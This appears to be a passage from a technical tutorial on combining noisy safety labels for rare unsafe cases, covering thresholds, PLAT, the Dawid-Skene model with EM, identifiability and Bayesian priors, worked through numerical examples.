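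Raters who demand more evidence give fewer "unacceptable" labels to safe and unsafe situations alike, so the labels they do give are stronger evidence. The raters in the example have a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. The standard model of such judgements assumes that the evidence follows a normal curve of the same width for each class. Under that model, equally perceptive raters who missed unsafe situations as often as they raised false alarms on safe ones would have a hit rate of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.22. A vote among them would find about 47 of the 50 unsafe situations, with about ten false alarms. The original raters could tell safe from unsafe just as well, but the vote missed unsafe situations because these raters were cautious and the bar was six labels. Lowering the bar to two recovers most of those situations.

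Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in the title of their study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If a rater's attention has drifted, the label contains little information about the situation, and no threshold for calling a situation unsafe will recover what the rater didn't see.

#### Feedback can change the direction of the effect

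When a category is rare, people can become either more or less reluctant to answer "yes". Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "no" in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. They also describe experiments without feedback in which people stretched a category to include milder cases as it became rarer. People who rarely answer "yes" may start to doubt their own standard, whereas those who get feedback are repeatedly told that "no" was correct.

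Judging a chatbot's reply is closer to sorting than to searching, so without feedback, rarity might not change the hit rate, or might even raise it. But people can also become cautious without feedback. Epping and colleagues' students received none during the main part of the experiment, but the researchers told them before each block what share of the images showed blasts. Telling safety raters that "nearly all of these replies are fine" could plausibly make them cautious too.

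Many labelling platforms check their raters by mixing in test items with known answers and giving feedback on them. In Epping and colleagues' second experiment, 20 per cent of the images that all 290 participants labelled showed blast cells, but the share of blasts among the test items was 20 per cent for some participants and 50 per cent for others. In the 20 per cent group, individuals who answered yes or no missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 per cent of the other cells. In the 50 per cent group, misses were less common and false alarms more common, so the two rates were much closer. A team can therefore change its hit rate by changing the mix of test items, even with the same raters judging the same situations.

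The same experiment shows that a cutoff of one half can work badly for cautious raters. Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers used the test items to correct each person's answers, then averaged nine answers per image. In one set of labels from the group whose test items were 20 per cent blasts, about three-quarters of the images with an average between about 0.29 and 0.43 showed blasts. A cutoff of one half would call all of these images safe. When the researchers also used the test items to correct the averages, the crowd's miss rate fell to about 9 per cent, with a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent.

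None of these experiments asked people to judge an AI system's behaviour. The closest is a study, described by Caruso and colleagues, in which people watched moving scenes for road hazards and became more cautious about rare ones only when they received feedback. How strongly rarity affects safety raters is therefore uncertain, but a team can measure it by giving the same raters one batch in which known unsafe situations are common and another in which they are rare.

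### Flagging a situation on a single label

The simplest alternative to a vote is to flag any situation with at least one "unacceptable" label. Centaur Labs, the company behind the platform in Epping and colleagues' experiment, recommends a version of this for rare answers that its labellers tend to miss. By default, the company accepts an answer once it leads the runner-up by at least three votes. Its help page *Thresholding* suggests that a single vote can be enough for a rare answer. Under this rule, an item that four people marked "true" and one marked "corrupted" counts as corrupted.

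For blind spots, flagging a situation if at least one label is "unsafe" is exactly right when raters never raise false alarms. With even a small false-alarm rate, however, extra labels cause more safe situations to be flagged. In the example, each label on a safe situation has a 2 per cent chance of being a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 18 per cent with ten labels, 33 per cent with 20 and 64 per cent with 50. Recall is already 97 per cent with ten labels, so additional labels mostly flag safe situations. If the false-alarm rate were 10 per cent, as it might well be for labels inferred from behaviour, ten labels would flag about 620 of the 950 safe situations.

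The rule works better as a way to choose what to review. In the example it selects about 222 situations, including 49 of the 50 unsafe ones. An expert who checked only those would do less than a quarter of the work of checking everything. Centaur Labs also advises users to review the items where at least one person chose the rare answer.

If 222 is still too many, a model can help rank them. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) presents a method for estimating how common an under-reported condition is, and also tests it on online comments. The researchers trained a model on majority-vote labels and compared its estimates with the share of raters who had called each comment toxic. Among comments that the vote had labeled non-toxic, those with a high estimated probability of toxicity had been called toxic by a larger share of raters. The researchers call these comments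 "hidden toxic" and suggest reviewing them further.

### PLAT and the search for a better threshold

A team that wants a threshold between one unsafe label and a majority needs a way to choose it. The table at the start of this section relies on known rates, which a team may not have. *Imbalanced Multiple Noisy Labeling for Supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Sheng, 2013) presents PLAT (Positive LAbel frequency Threshold), which chooses the threshold from the labels alone, without information about how good the raters are or how common each class is. It is designed for raters who lean towards one answer.

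A majority vote compares each item's share of positive labels (here, "unacceptable") with one half. PLAT instead adjusts the threshold to suit the dataset and applies it to every item, so if raters are reluctant to say "unacceptable", three labels in ten may be enough. In *Machine Learning with Crowdsourcing*, Sheng and Zhang (2019) contrast PLAT, which only looks for a good threshold, with models such as Dawid–Skene, which describe how each label came about.

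This corrects the vote's main fault, the assumption that the threshold should always be one half. Trying it also seems to carry little risk. In simulations on eight datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that PLAT did almost exactly as well as a majority vote when raters did not lean toward either label. *Imbalanced Multiple Noisy Labeling* (2015), their longer paper, reports that PLAT beat other aggregation methods on eight sets of real labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In Singer and colleagues' later comparison, it had high recall but also many false alarms.

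PLAT's weakness is that the share of "unacceptable" labels leaves out how many labels there were and who gave them. With the example's rates and prevalence, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities for three situations where 20 per cent of the labels are "unacceptable".

| Labels | Share "unacceptable" | Probability that the situation is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 45% |
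| 4 of 20 | 20% | 92% |

Any single threshold on the share of unsafe labels treats all three cases alike, and it gives a careful rater's label the same weight as one from someone who objects to everything.

When unsafe situations are rare, it is harder to tell how many "unacceptable" labels should mark a situation as unsafe. If half of the 1,000 situations were unsafe, the number with zero, one, two, three and four "unacceptable" labels would be about 423, 144, 124, 134 and 100. The small dip at two suggests where to divide safe situations from unsafe ones. With only 50 unsafe situations, the numbers would be about 778, 164, 26, 14 and 10, which fall at every step and have no dip to show where to draw the line.

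A latent-class model can still use the label counts to estimate the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the prevalence together. Across all 1,000 situations in the example, 3.4 per cent of labels are "unacceptable". If that chance were the same for every situation, only about four would receive three or more "unacceptable" labels, but about 32 do. That excess is hard to explain unless some situations receive "unacceptable" labels far more often than others. The model uses the size and shape of the excess to make its estimates.

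## Estimate the true labels with the Dawid–Skene model

Fitting the Dawid–Skene model means finding the prevalence, hit rate and false-alarm rate that make the collected labels most probable. Bayes' rule then converts each situation's labels into a posterior probability that the situation is unsafe. The calculation needs no true labels, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions about how raters produce their labels.

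### How the model supposes that labels arise

*Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise* (Zhao, 2026) explains the model in two steps. First, the model draws the situation's true label, which is "unsafe" with a probability equal to the prevalence. Then each rater gives a label that may be wrong, following a personal error pattern described by that rater's confusion matrix.

The Dawid–Skene model leaves out differences in difficulty between situations, so a given rater is equally likely to object to every unsafe one. It also leaves out any influence raters have on each other. Once the true label is fixed, knowing one rater's answer doesn't help predict another's. Zhao regards this independence as a useful baseline and lists cases where it fails, such as raters who discuss the items, crowdworkers who copy each other, and AI raters that share a prompt template.

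The model also makes an assumption about missing labels, since raters rarely label everything. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) adds a third step to the description of how labels arise, in which each label is present with a probability that depends on the rater and the item. The model then uses only the labels that are present, not the pattern of which ones are missing. If raters tend to skip the chatbot replies that disturb them most, missing labels are evidence of danger that the model doesn't use.

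*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field, identifies the Dawid–Skene model as a naive Bayes model, the type behind many early spam filters. It treats each rater's label as separate evidence about whether a situation is unsafe, just as a naive Bayes spam filter treats each word as separate evidence about whether a message is spam. Unlike a spam filter, which normally learns from messages that people have already sorted, the Dawid–Skene model learns from situations whose true labels are unknown.

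### The likelihood

The formulas are shortest when all raters share one confusion matrix. Let π be the prevalence, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, and suppose a situation has u "unacceptable" and a "acceptable" labels. The probability of those labels is

π hᵘ(1 − h)ᵃ + (1 − π) fᵘ(1 − f)ᵃ

The labels could have come about in two ways. Either the situation is unsafe, and the raters objected u times and missed the problem a times, or it is safe, and they raised u false alarms and were right a times. The formula weights each explanation by how common that kind of situation is and adds the two.

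In the 1,000-situation example, the prevalence is 0.05, the hit rate 0.3 and the false-alarm rate 0.02. If a situation receives three "unacceptable" and seven "acceptable" labels, the probability that it is unsafe and receives those labels is 0.05 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.000111. The probability that it is safe and receives them is 0.95 × 0.02³ × 0.98⁷, or about 0.0000066. Both numbers are tiny because any particular sequence of ten labels is improbable, but the first is about 17 times the second, so the situation is about 17 times as likely to be unsafe as safe.

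The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of this quantity over all situations. The maximum likelihood estimates are the values of π, h and f that maximize this product, making the observed labels as probable as possible. Situations with the same labels contribute the same factor, so, as Pullin and colleagues point out, software can handle each distinct pattern once and count how often it occurs. In the example, this reduces 1,000 situations to eight label counts, few enough to handle in a spreadsheet.

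### The EM updates

No simple formula gives the maximum, because the rates and the true labels depend on each other. Do and Batzoglou's *What is the expectation maximization algorithm?* explains EM with two coins of unknown bias. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it ten times, repeating this for a total of five sets. If a record shows which coin was used for each set, each coin's bias can be estimated as its share of heads. Without that record, EM guesses how probable each coin is for each set, estimates the biases from those guesses, and uses the biases to improve the guesses.

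The true label corresponds to which coin was tossed, and the ten labels correspond to the ten tosses. In the coin experiment, both coins are equally likely to be chosen, but here EM must also estimate the share of unsafe situations.

The E-step (for "expectation") calculates each situation's posterior probability q from the current rates:

q = π hᵘ(1 − h)ᵃ / [π hᵘ(1 − h)ᵃ + (1 − π) fᵘ(1 − f)ᵃ]

This is Bayes' rule again. The unsafe explanation's contribution to the likelihood goes on top, and both contributions together go underneath.

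The M-step (for "maximisation") recalculates the rates, treating a situation with q = 0.8 as 80 per cent of an unsafe situation and 20 per cent of a safe one. With N situations in all, and Σ meaning a sum over them,

π = Σ q / N

h = Σ q u / Σ q (u + a)

f = Σ (1 − q) u / Σ (1 − q)(u + a)

The prevalence is the average posterior probability that a situation is unsafe. The hit rate is the share of labels that are "unacceptable", with each label weighted by the probability that its situation is unsafe. The false-alarm rate is the same share, but with each label weighted by the probability that its situation is safe.

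It is worth checking that a software implementation includes π. The pseudocode in *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining judgements by language models, does not weight the two explanations by prevalence, which amounts to assuming that half of all items belong to each class. With the example's true rates, that omission would raise the posterior from 3.7 to 42 per cent for a situation with one "unacceptable" label in ten, and from 44.5 to 94 per cent for a situation with two.

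### Running EM on the thousand situations

Ramakrishnan and colleagues start EM by setting each situation's probability of being unsafe to the share of its labels that are "unacceptable". A situation with three "unacceptable" labels out of ten starts at 0.3.

Of the 10,000 labels on the 1,000 situations, 342 are "unacceptable", so the starting guesses average 0.034, which is the first estimate of prevalence. For the hit rate, a situation with three "unacceptable" labels out of ten counts as 0.3 of an unsafe situation, so it contributes 3 labels, 0.9 of them "unacceptable". Over all situations, the total is 80 "unacceptable" labels out of 342, a hit rate of 0.234. The remaining 262 "unacceptable" labels are among the 9,658 labels counted toward safe situations, so the false-alarm rate is 0.027.

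Those rates go into the E-step, and the new posteriors go back into the M-step. The table shows how the estimates move.

| | Prevalence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.034 | 0.234 | 0.027 |
| Round 2 | 0.045 | 0.308 | 0.021 |
| Round 3 | 0.047 | 0.316 | 0.020 |
| At convergence | 0.049 | 0.309 | 0.020 |
| True rates | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.020 |

The posteriors change a good deal more than the rates do.

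| "Unacceptable" labels out of ten | Situations | Starting guess | After round 1 | At convergence | With the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 778 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 164 | 10% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 26 | 20% | 28.0% | 42.6% | 44.5% |
| 3 | 14 | 30% | 81.0% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 40% | 97.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 5 to 7 | 8 | 50–70% | 99.8% or more | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

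After a single round, the estimated probability that a situation is unacceptable falls from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent for situations with one "unacceptable" label, and rises from 30 per cent to 81 per cent for those with three. The estimates for situations with two such labels take longest to converge, because either explanation could account for their labels.

The final estimates are this accurate because the counts are those the model predicts, rounded to whole situations. Real counts would vary around these predictions, and with only 50 unsafe situations, the estimates could be much less accurate.

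Calling a situation unsafe when its posterior exceeds one half flags the same 32 situations as a simple rule of three or more "unacceptable" labels. Because the raters share a confusion matrix and every situation has ten labels, more "unacceptable" labels always mean a higher posterior, so the model ranks situations in the same order as a plain count. It can only set the threshold, which it does here without being given the rates.

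The posteriors also give an estimate of how many unsafe situations were left unflagged. Their sum over the 968 unflagged situations is about 18, with 11 of that total coming from the 26 situations with two "unacceptable" labels. The estimated recall is therefore about 64 per cent, while the true recall is 62 per cent. A team could make this estimate without any true labels, but faults in the model's assumptions would affect it.

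#### When to stop

Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way of reaching the maximum likelihood estimates. It is sure in that no round lowers the likelihood. Zhao reports that EM typically takes 5 to 20 rounds, with most of the improvement in the first two or three. Zhao suggests stopping when the posteriors change by less than a small amount such as 0.0001, which takes about 20 rounds in the example. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) stops when the likelihood changes by less than a millionth.

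Both rules measure the size of the last step, not the distance left to convergence. Late in the example, each round closes only about a quarter of the remaining gap, so that distance is about three times the last step. This is harmless with a tolerance of 0.0001. But if a team stopped once the posteriors moved by less than one percentage point, the posteriors for situations with two "unacceptable" labels would still be about two percentage points short of their converged values.

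#### Where to start

The first guess matters more than the stopping rule, especially when unsafe situations are rare. Zhao starts from the majority vote. In the example, the vote marks only three situations "unsafe", so the first estimates are a prevalence of 0.003 and a hit rate of 0.63. EM still reaches the same answer from these estimates, but it takes longer.

Starting from the vote would fail for the car's ten road situations. The vote called all ten safe, so the first estimate of prevalence would be zero, which would make every later posterior zero too. Starting from each situation's average label avoids this, because any situation with an "unacceptable" label starts above zero. Giving every situation the same starting probability also fails, because the estimated hit rate and false-alarm rate are then equal. The labels therefore provide no evidence, and the estimates don't change in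 the next round.

The starting values also determine which of the two groups is called "unsafe". A prevalence of 0.05 with a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 makes the labels exactly as probable as a prevalence of 0.95 with a hit rate of 0.02 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. Starting from label averages leads to the first solution, because it assumes that raters object more often to unsafe situations than to safe ones. If most raters did the opposite, the model would confuse safe situations with unsafe ones, with no sign of an error. Passonneau and Carpenter make the same point about raters who deliberately give wrong answers. The model can cope with a few of them, but with too many it cannot tell which answers are correct.

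### Why three labels can outweigh seven

A situation that seven out of ten raters passed can still have a 94 per cent posterior probability of being unsafe, because these raters miss most unsafe situations and rarely object to safe ones. Their hit rate is 0.3, so three objections is the most common result for an unsafe situation, occurring 27 per cent of the time. Their false-alarm rate is 0.02, so a safe situation gets exactly three objections only 0.08 per cent of the time. Getting three objections is therefore 320 times as probable for an unsafe situation. Safe situations are 19 times as common, so the odds that this one is unsafe are 320 to 19, or about 17 to 1.

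Each of the seven "acceptable" labels multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.98, or about 0.71, so together they divide the odds by about 10.5. But the three "unacceptable" labels multiply the odds by 15 each, or 3,375 in total.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so the model works like a weighted vote. Every situation starts at −2.94, the natural logarithm of the prior odds. Each "unacceptable" label adds 2.71 and each "acceptable" label subtracts 0.34, so about eight "acceptable" labels cancel one "unacceptable" label. A total above zero means the situation is more likely unsafe than safe. Three "unacceptable" and seven "acceptable" labels give a total of 2.82, while two "unacceptable" and eight "acceptable" labels give −0.22.

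*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* describes the fitted model as a weighted voting rule. Passonneau and Carpenter accept the resemblance but argue that weighted voting is the wrong way to infer true labels. The disagreement is mostly about whether a rater's weight can depend on the answer. An ordinary weighted vote gives each rater one weight for every answer, while the Dawid–Skene model lets the weight vary with the answer, so someone who rarely objects can have a lot of weight when objecting and hardly any when approving.

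The model estimates the weights from the data, so three labels will not always outweigh seven. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1, each "unacceptable" label would multiply the odds by only 3, and the same three labels out of ten would give the situation a 20 per cent probability of being unsafe.

### One confusion matrix or one for each rater

Dawid and Skene's original version gives every rater a separate confusion matrix. In the likelihood and the E-step, hᵘ(1 − h)ᵃ becomes a product with one factor per rater. Rater j contributes hⱼ to the unsafe explanation after answering "unacceptable" and 1 − hⱼ after answering "acceptable". The safe explanation uses fⱼ in the same way. The M-step for rater j's hit rate is

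hⱼ = Σ q over the situations j called "unacceptable" / Σ q over all the situations j labelled

The formula gives the share of probable unsafe situations seen by this rater that the rater objected to. Replacing q with 1 − q gives the rater's false-alarm rate. The prevalence is still the average of all the posteriors.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the pooled version for blind spots, with a single matrix for all labels. Pullin and colleagues call this the "homogeneous" model and note that ordinary Dawid–Skene software can fit it if every label in the data is listed under the same rater. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, trace the two-label form to a 2004 proposal by Albert and Dodd.

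Pooling makes sense for the ambulance problem, where the conflict comes from the vehicles and hardly at all from who was supervising. It makes less sense for chatbot replies, where all the raters see the same text but may judge it differently. The table uses three invented raters to show the differences that a pooled matrix would average out.

| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Effect of "unacceptable" on the odds | Effect of "acceptable" on the odds |
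|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom objects | 0.3 | 0.02 | × 15 | × 0.71 |
| Objects readily | 0.8 | 0.2 | × 4 | × 0.25 |
| Labels at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | × 1 | × 1 |

The first rater's objections are the strongest evidence that a situation is unsafe, while the second rater's approvals are the strongest evidence that it is safe. The third rater's labels have no effect. Passonneau and Carpenter show that the same is true of any rater whose answers are unrelated to the truth, because the two rows of that rater's confusion matrix are identical and cancel out. Such raters therefore don't have to be found and removed first. Even a rater who always gave the wrong answer would be informative, provided the other raters were good enough for the model to estimate that rater's error rates.

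The Dawid–Skene model's advantage over a majority vote depends on how much the raters differ. Zhao simulated 80 items in three classes, each labelled by three of four raters: an expert, a fairly good rater, one with a strong bias and one who guessed at random. The model identified 78.8 per cent of the true labels and the majority vote 71.2 per cent. When Zhao replaced the guesser with a rater who was right 70 per cent of the time, the model's lead shrank to 1.2 points, or one item. The rarest class made up a fifth of the items, so we can infer little from this simulation about data in which one situation in a hundred is unsafe.

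Paun and colleagues tested six models on four sets of real labels and found that those describing individual raters generally did better. They also warn that models that treat each rater entirely separately can overfit, because the estimates for a rater with few labels may reflect chance patterns rather than lasting habits. The pooled version estimates three numbers, while the per-rater version estimates one prevalence and two rates for every rater, or 201 numbers for 100 raters. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each rater's rates towards the group's average, most strongly for raters with few labels.

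With only two raters and two labels, many different sets of rates fit the data equally well. The raters can produce four combinations of labels, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply only three independent numbers to estimate the per-rater model's five unknowns. Outside information can help to choose between these sets. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combined the labels of two language models, took its initial estimates of prevalence and both confusion matrices from 400 examples that people had labelled.

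### When safe situations never receive an "unacceptable" label

When the supervisor makes no errors, Ramakrishnan and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate at zero, which leaves only the prevalence and the hit rate to estimate in the pooled model.

Any situation with an "unacceptable" label now has a posterior of exactly 1, because the factor fᵘ makes the safe explanation's contribution zero. For a situation with a "acceptable" labels and no others, the posterior is

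π(1 − h)ᵃ / [π(1 − h)ᵃ + 1 − π]

The numerator is the probability that the situation is unsafe and the supervisor has so far seen only harmless cases. The denominator adds the probability that the situation is safe, in which case it can only be labeled "acceptable".

This probability falls slowly when harmful encounters are rare. Suppose one in ten situations is unsafe and, as with the ambulance, one in ten encounters with an unsafe situation is harmful. The table starts with a situation nobody has labelled yet.

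| "Acceptable" labels, with no "unacceptable" ones | Probability that the situation is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 3.7% |
| 23 | 1.0% |
| 45 | 0.1% |

Ten uneventful encounters with a large white vehicle thus remove less than two-thirds of the risk, and it takes 45 to bring the risk below one in a thousand. EM works here without modification. The posteriors of situations with an objection stay at 1, and each round updates only the prevalence, the hit rate and the posteriors of situations without an objection.

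The constraint is dangerous if it is false. In the 1,000-situation example, 222 situations have at least one "unacceptable" label, and 173 or 174 of them are safe. The constrained model would give all 222 a 100 per cent probability of being unsafe. Most of them have only one "unacceptable" label out of ten, so the model could fit the data only by assuming that raters usually miss the problem. Its best fit is a hit rate of 0.10 and a prevalence of 0.34, nearly seven times the true prevalence. Even a situation with ten "acceptable" labels would then have a 15 per cent probability of being unsafe, when the correct figure is 0.2 per cent.

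Even if nobody sets the false-alarm rate to zero, EM may estimate it as zero. Pullin and colleagues observe that EM often returns estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which they consider implausible, and that Dawid and Skene's original results include some. An estimated zero has the same effect as an imposed one, so a single "unacceptable" label becomes proof.

### The white vehicle again

If the false-alarm rate is even slightly above zero, the white vehicle's one "unacceptable" label in ten no longer proves that it is unsafe. The table varies only the false-alarm rate and keeps the prevalence and the hit rate at 0.1.

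| False-alarm rate | Posterior with one "unacceptable" label in ten | Posterior with none in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.7% |
| 0.001 | 81.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.005 | 47.4% | 3.9% |
| 0.02 | 20.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the white vehicle has about a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. With a cutoff of one half, the model would still label it "safe", as the majority vote did. The model would overrule the vote at that cutoff only if the false-alarm rate were below about 0.45 per cent, or about one false alarm per 220 labels on safe situations. In the last row, raters object to safe and unsafe situations equally often, so their labels do not change the initial probability.

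The model's advantage at 2 per cent is again that it gives a probability, which is 20.5 per cent for the white vehicle and 4.5 per cent for a situation with ten "acceptable" labels. An engineer with time to review only a few situations would know to start with the white vehicle. A cutoff below one half, chosen to reflect how serious it would be to hit an ambulance, could flag the white vehicle and pass the other situation.

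The two methods differ more as the car meets more vehicles. If one label in ten continues to be "unacceptable", the vote never changes, but the posterior probability that the situation is unsafe rises to 37 per cent with two "unacceptable" labels in 20, 58 per cent with three in 30 and 88 per cent with five in 50. Each additional ten labels in that proportion are about 2.3 times as probable for an unsafe situation as for a safe one, because only about one label in 50 is a false alarm when the situation is safe.

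## Make sure there is enough data on unsafe situations

In the 1,000-situation example, EM recovered the rates from ten labels per situation. The example had 50 unsafe situations and one set of rates for all raters. If each situation has too few labels, very different rates can fit the data equally well, and collecting more situations won't fix this. The estimated hit rate also depends mostly on chance when there are too few unsafe situations.

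### How many labels each situation needs

Suppose each situation in the example had only two labels. Zero, one or two of them could be "unacceptable". The shares of situations with each count add up to 1, so the data would provide only two independent numbers to estimate three unknowns. Every row of this table predicts the same result for 1,000 situations: 937 with no "unacceptable" label, 58 with one and five with two.

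| Prevalence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | With a third label, situations that all three raters call "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.50 | 0.026 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.020 | 1.4 |
| 24% | 0.14 | 0 | 0.7 |

A third label distinguishes the rows, as the last column shows. Parameters are identifiable if different values always predict different data. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 proof by Blischke that a model like this with m classes needs at least 2m − 1 labels per item for its parameters to be identifiable, which is three labels for two classes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) shows that the number rises to five if labels on the same item are correlated to an unknown degree.

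Three labels per situation are a minimum, because identifiability assumes unlimited data. In a real set of 1,000 situations with three labels each, the expected counts differ by at most about four situations between rows, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

Three raters who label everything can produce eight patterns of labels, which give seven independent frequencies. If each rater has separate error rates, the model has seven unknowns, which are the prevalence of unsafe situations and two error rates for each rater. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) makes the same count for three diagnostic tests. Two raters give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

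A model can have infinitely many solutions even when there are more independent frequencies than unknowns. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) gives an example with three classes, 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies. For two classes, it proves that three independent labels are enough for a unique solution for almost all parameter values. One exception is when a rater guesses, because their hit rate then equals their false-alarm rate. If one of three raters guesses, the problem reduces to the two-rater problem.

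Two raters can be enough if they label two sets of situations with different prevalences of unsafe situations. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed this with two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. Each group gave three independent frequencies, so there were six numbers to estimate six unknowns: two prevalences and two error rates for each test.

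The estimated prevalences were 3 and 72 per cent, and the tests missed an estimated 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of cases. In an earlier study of patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the same tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups, and Lewis and Torgerson warn that it can perform very poorly when the prevalences are similar.

### Telling the model which class is unsafe

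More data cannot prevent the safe and unsafe classes from being swapped, because the swapped solution fits the data just as well as the correct one, however many labels there are.

Sensible starting values can usually stop the fit from switching between solutions with very accurate raters and solutions with very inaccurate ones. *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, a post on the forum for the statistical software Stan, supplies starting values for the prevalence and the raters' responses. According to the post, the fit switches without them.

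A constraint prevents swapping more reliably. Zhang and Martinez require the two error rates to add up to less than 1, which is the same as requiring the hit rate to exceed the false-alarm rate. This allows a hit rate of 0.3 if the false-alarm rate is lower. Requiring raters to be right more than half the time in each class would also prevent swapping, but it would exclude the true rates in the example.

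Expert labels can also determine which way round the classes go. Paun and colleagues used a small random sample of items with known answers for this, about five per class. But when 1 per cent of situations are unsafe, an expert would have to check about 500 random situations to find five unsafe ones.

Keeping the constraint is safer even when some expert labels are available. Zhang and Martinez asked seven AI models to judge, ten times per item, whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. In settings where the judges could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, they revealed the true labels of 5 per cent of the items and dropped the constraint. Six of the 15 fits then ranked the items in reverse order.

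The constraint gives the wrong answer if raters object more often to safe situations than to unsafe ones. This happened in seven of the study's 42 settings, and in those seven the constrained model ranked items worse than chance. A team can detect this only by comparing labels with known answers.

### One unsafe situation for each rater

Suppose 50 raters label 1,000 situations, of which 1 per cent are unsafe, and each situation gets five labels. Each rater gives 100 labels, but on average only one of these is for an unsafe situation, because the ten unsafe situations receive only 50 labels in total. That is too few to judge how well each rater recognizes unsafe situations. If the team assigns situations at random, about a third of the raters see no unsafe situations, and only about a quarter see more than one.

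A rater who sees one unsafe situation and passes it has an estimated hit rate of 0/1 if the model classifies that situation correctly. EM can reach this estimate without the true labels. Suppose the rater also objects to two safe situations that nobody else objects to. The first rounds of EM give those two a small probability of being unsafe, so the rater's estimated hit rate is low. The rater's objections then count as evidence of safety, which lowers the two probabilities and, in turn, the next estimate of the hit rate.

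Once this rater's hit rate reaches zero, the model treats an "unacceptable" label from them as proof that a situation is safe. For example, five raters, including this one, might all call a new situation "unacceptable". If the other four have the usual hit rate of 0.3 and false-alarm rate of 0.02, their labels multiply the odds of danger by about 50,000. This rater's label then multiplies the odds by zero, so the model puts the probability of danger at zero.

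With a true hit rate of 0.3, about 19 of the 50 raters would see at least one unsafe situation and miss every one they saw.

### Adding a prior

A prior distribution prevents these extreme estimates by stating which hit rates are plausible before any labels come in. A Beta(6,4) prior works like ten earlier labels on unsafe situations, six of them hits and four of them misses. The rater's estimated hit rate, the mean of the posterior distribution, is then

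(6 + hits) / (10 + unsafe situations labelled)

For the rater who missed one unsafe situation, this gives a hit rate of 6/11, or 0.545. Adding 6 to the numerator and 10 to the denominator of the hit-rate formula has the same effect in the EM calculation.

The choice of prior matters a great deal when a rater has labelled few unsafe situations. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models* suggests a prior that amounts to Beta(5,1) when there are two labels. The table compares this prior with two others and with maximum likelihood, which uses no prior.

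| Method | Estimate before any data | After missing the only unsafe situation seen | After catching 6 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | none | 0 | 0.30 |
| Beta(6,4) | 0.60 | 0.545 | 0.40 |
| Beta(3,7) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Beta(5,1) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

If raters catch only 30 per cent of unsafe situations, Beta(6,4) is too optimistic. An estimate of 0.545 overstates the value of a rater's objections and makes approvals too reassuring. Five "acceptable" labels from raters with that estimate would divide the odds of danger by about 47, when they should divide them by only about 5. A prior intended to keep the model stable could therefore lead to unsafe situations being labelled acceptable. Lewis and Torgerson say anyone who uses an informative prior must be able to justify it with evidence, such as expert knowledge or earlier studies.

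The prevalence needs a suitable prior too. Stan's guide suggests one equivalent to Beta(3,3), which has the same effect as adding six situations, three of them unsafe. This makes little difference when the classes are balanced, but with ten unsafe situations in 1,000 it raises the estimated prevalence from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

### Pooling information across raters

A hierarchical Bayesian model achieves partial pooling by estimating the prior from the raters' data. It assumes that individual hit rates vary around a group average, and it estimates the average, the spread and each rater's rate together. It treats false-alarm rates the same way. If the group's hit rates roughly followed a Beta(3,7) distribution, a rater who missed the only unsafe situation they saw would get an estimated hit rate of about 3/11, or 0.27, and a rater who caught 14 of 20 would get about 17/30, or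 0.57.

The model pulls its estimates for different raters closer together when the raters are more alike. Paun and colleagues explain that it behaves like a model with one shared confusion matrix when raters are very similar, and like the ordinary Dawid–Skene model when they vary widely. In their comparison, models with this kind of pooling were best overall at predicting labels the researchers had held back.

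Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, tested a related model that pulls every rater's confusion matrix towards a common prior. They simulated three raters and three classes, the rarest making up 5 per cent of items. With 2,000 or more items, the ordinary Dawid–Skene model was slightly better at recovering true labels. With fewer items, its accuracy fell quickly, while that of the model with the prior stayed above 90 per cent. Because 80 per cent of items belonged to one class, this accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the rarest class.

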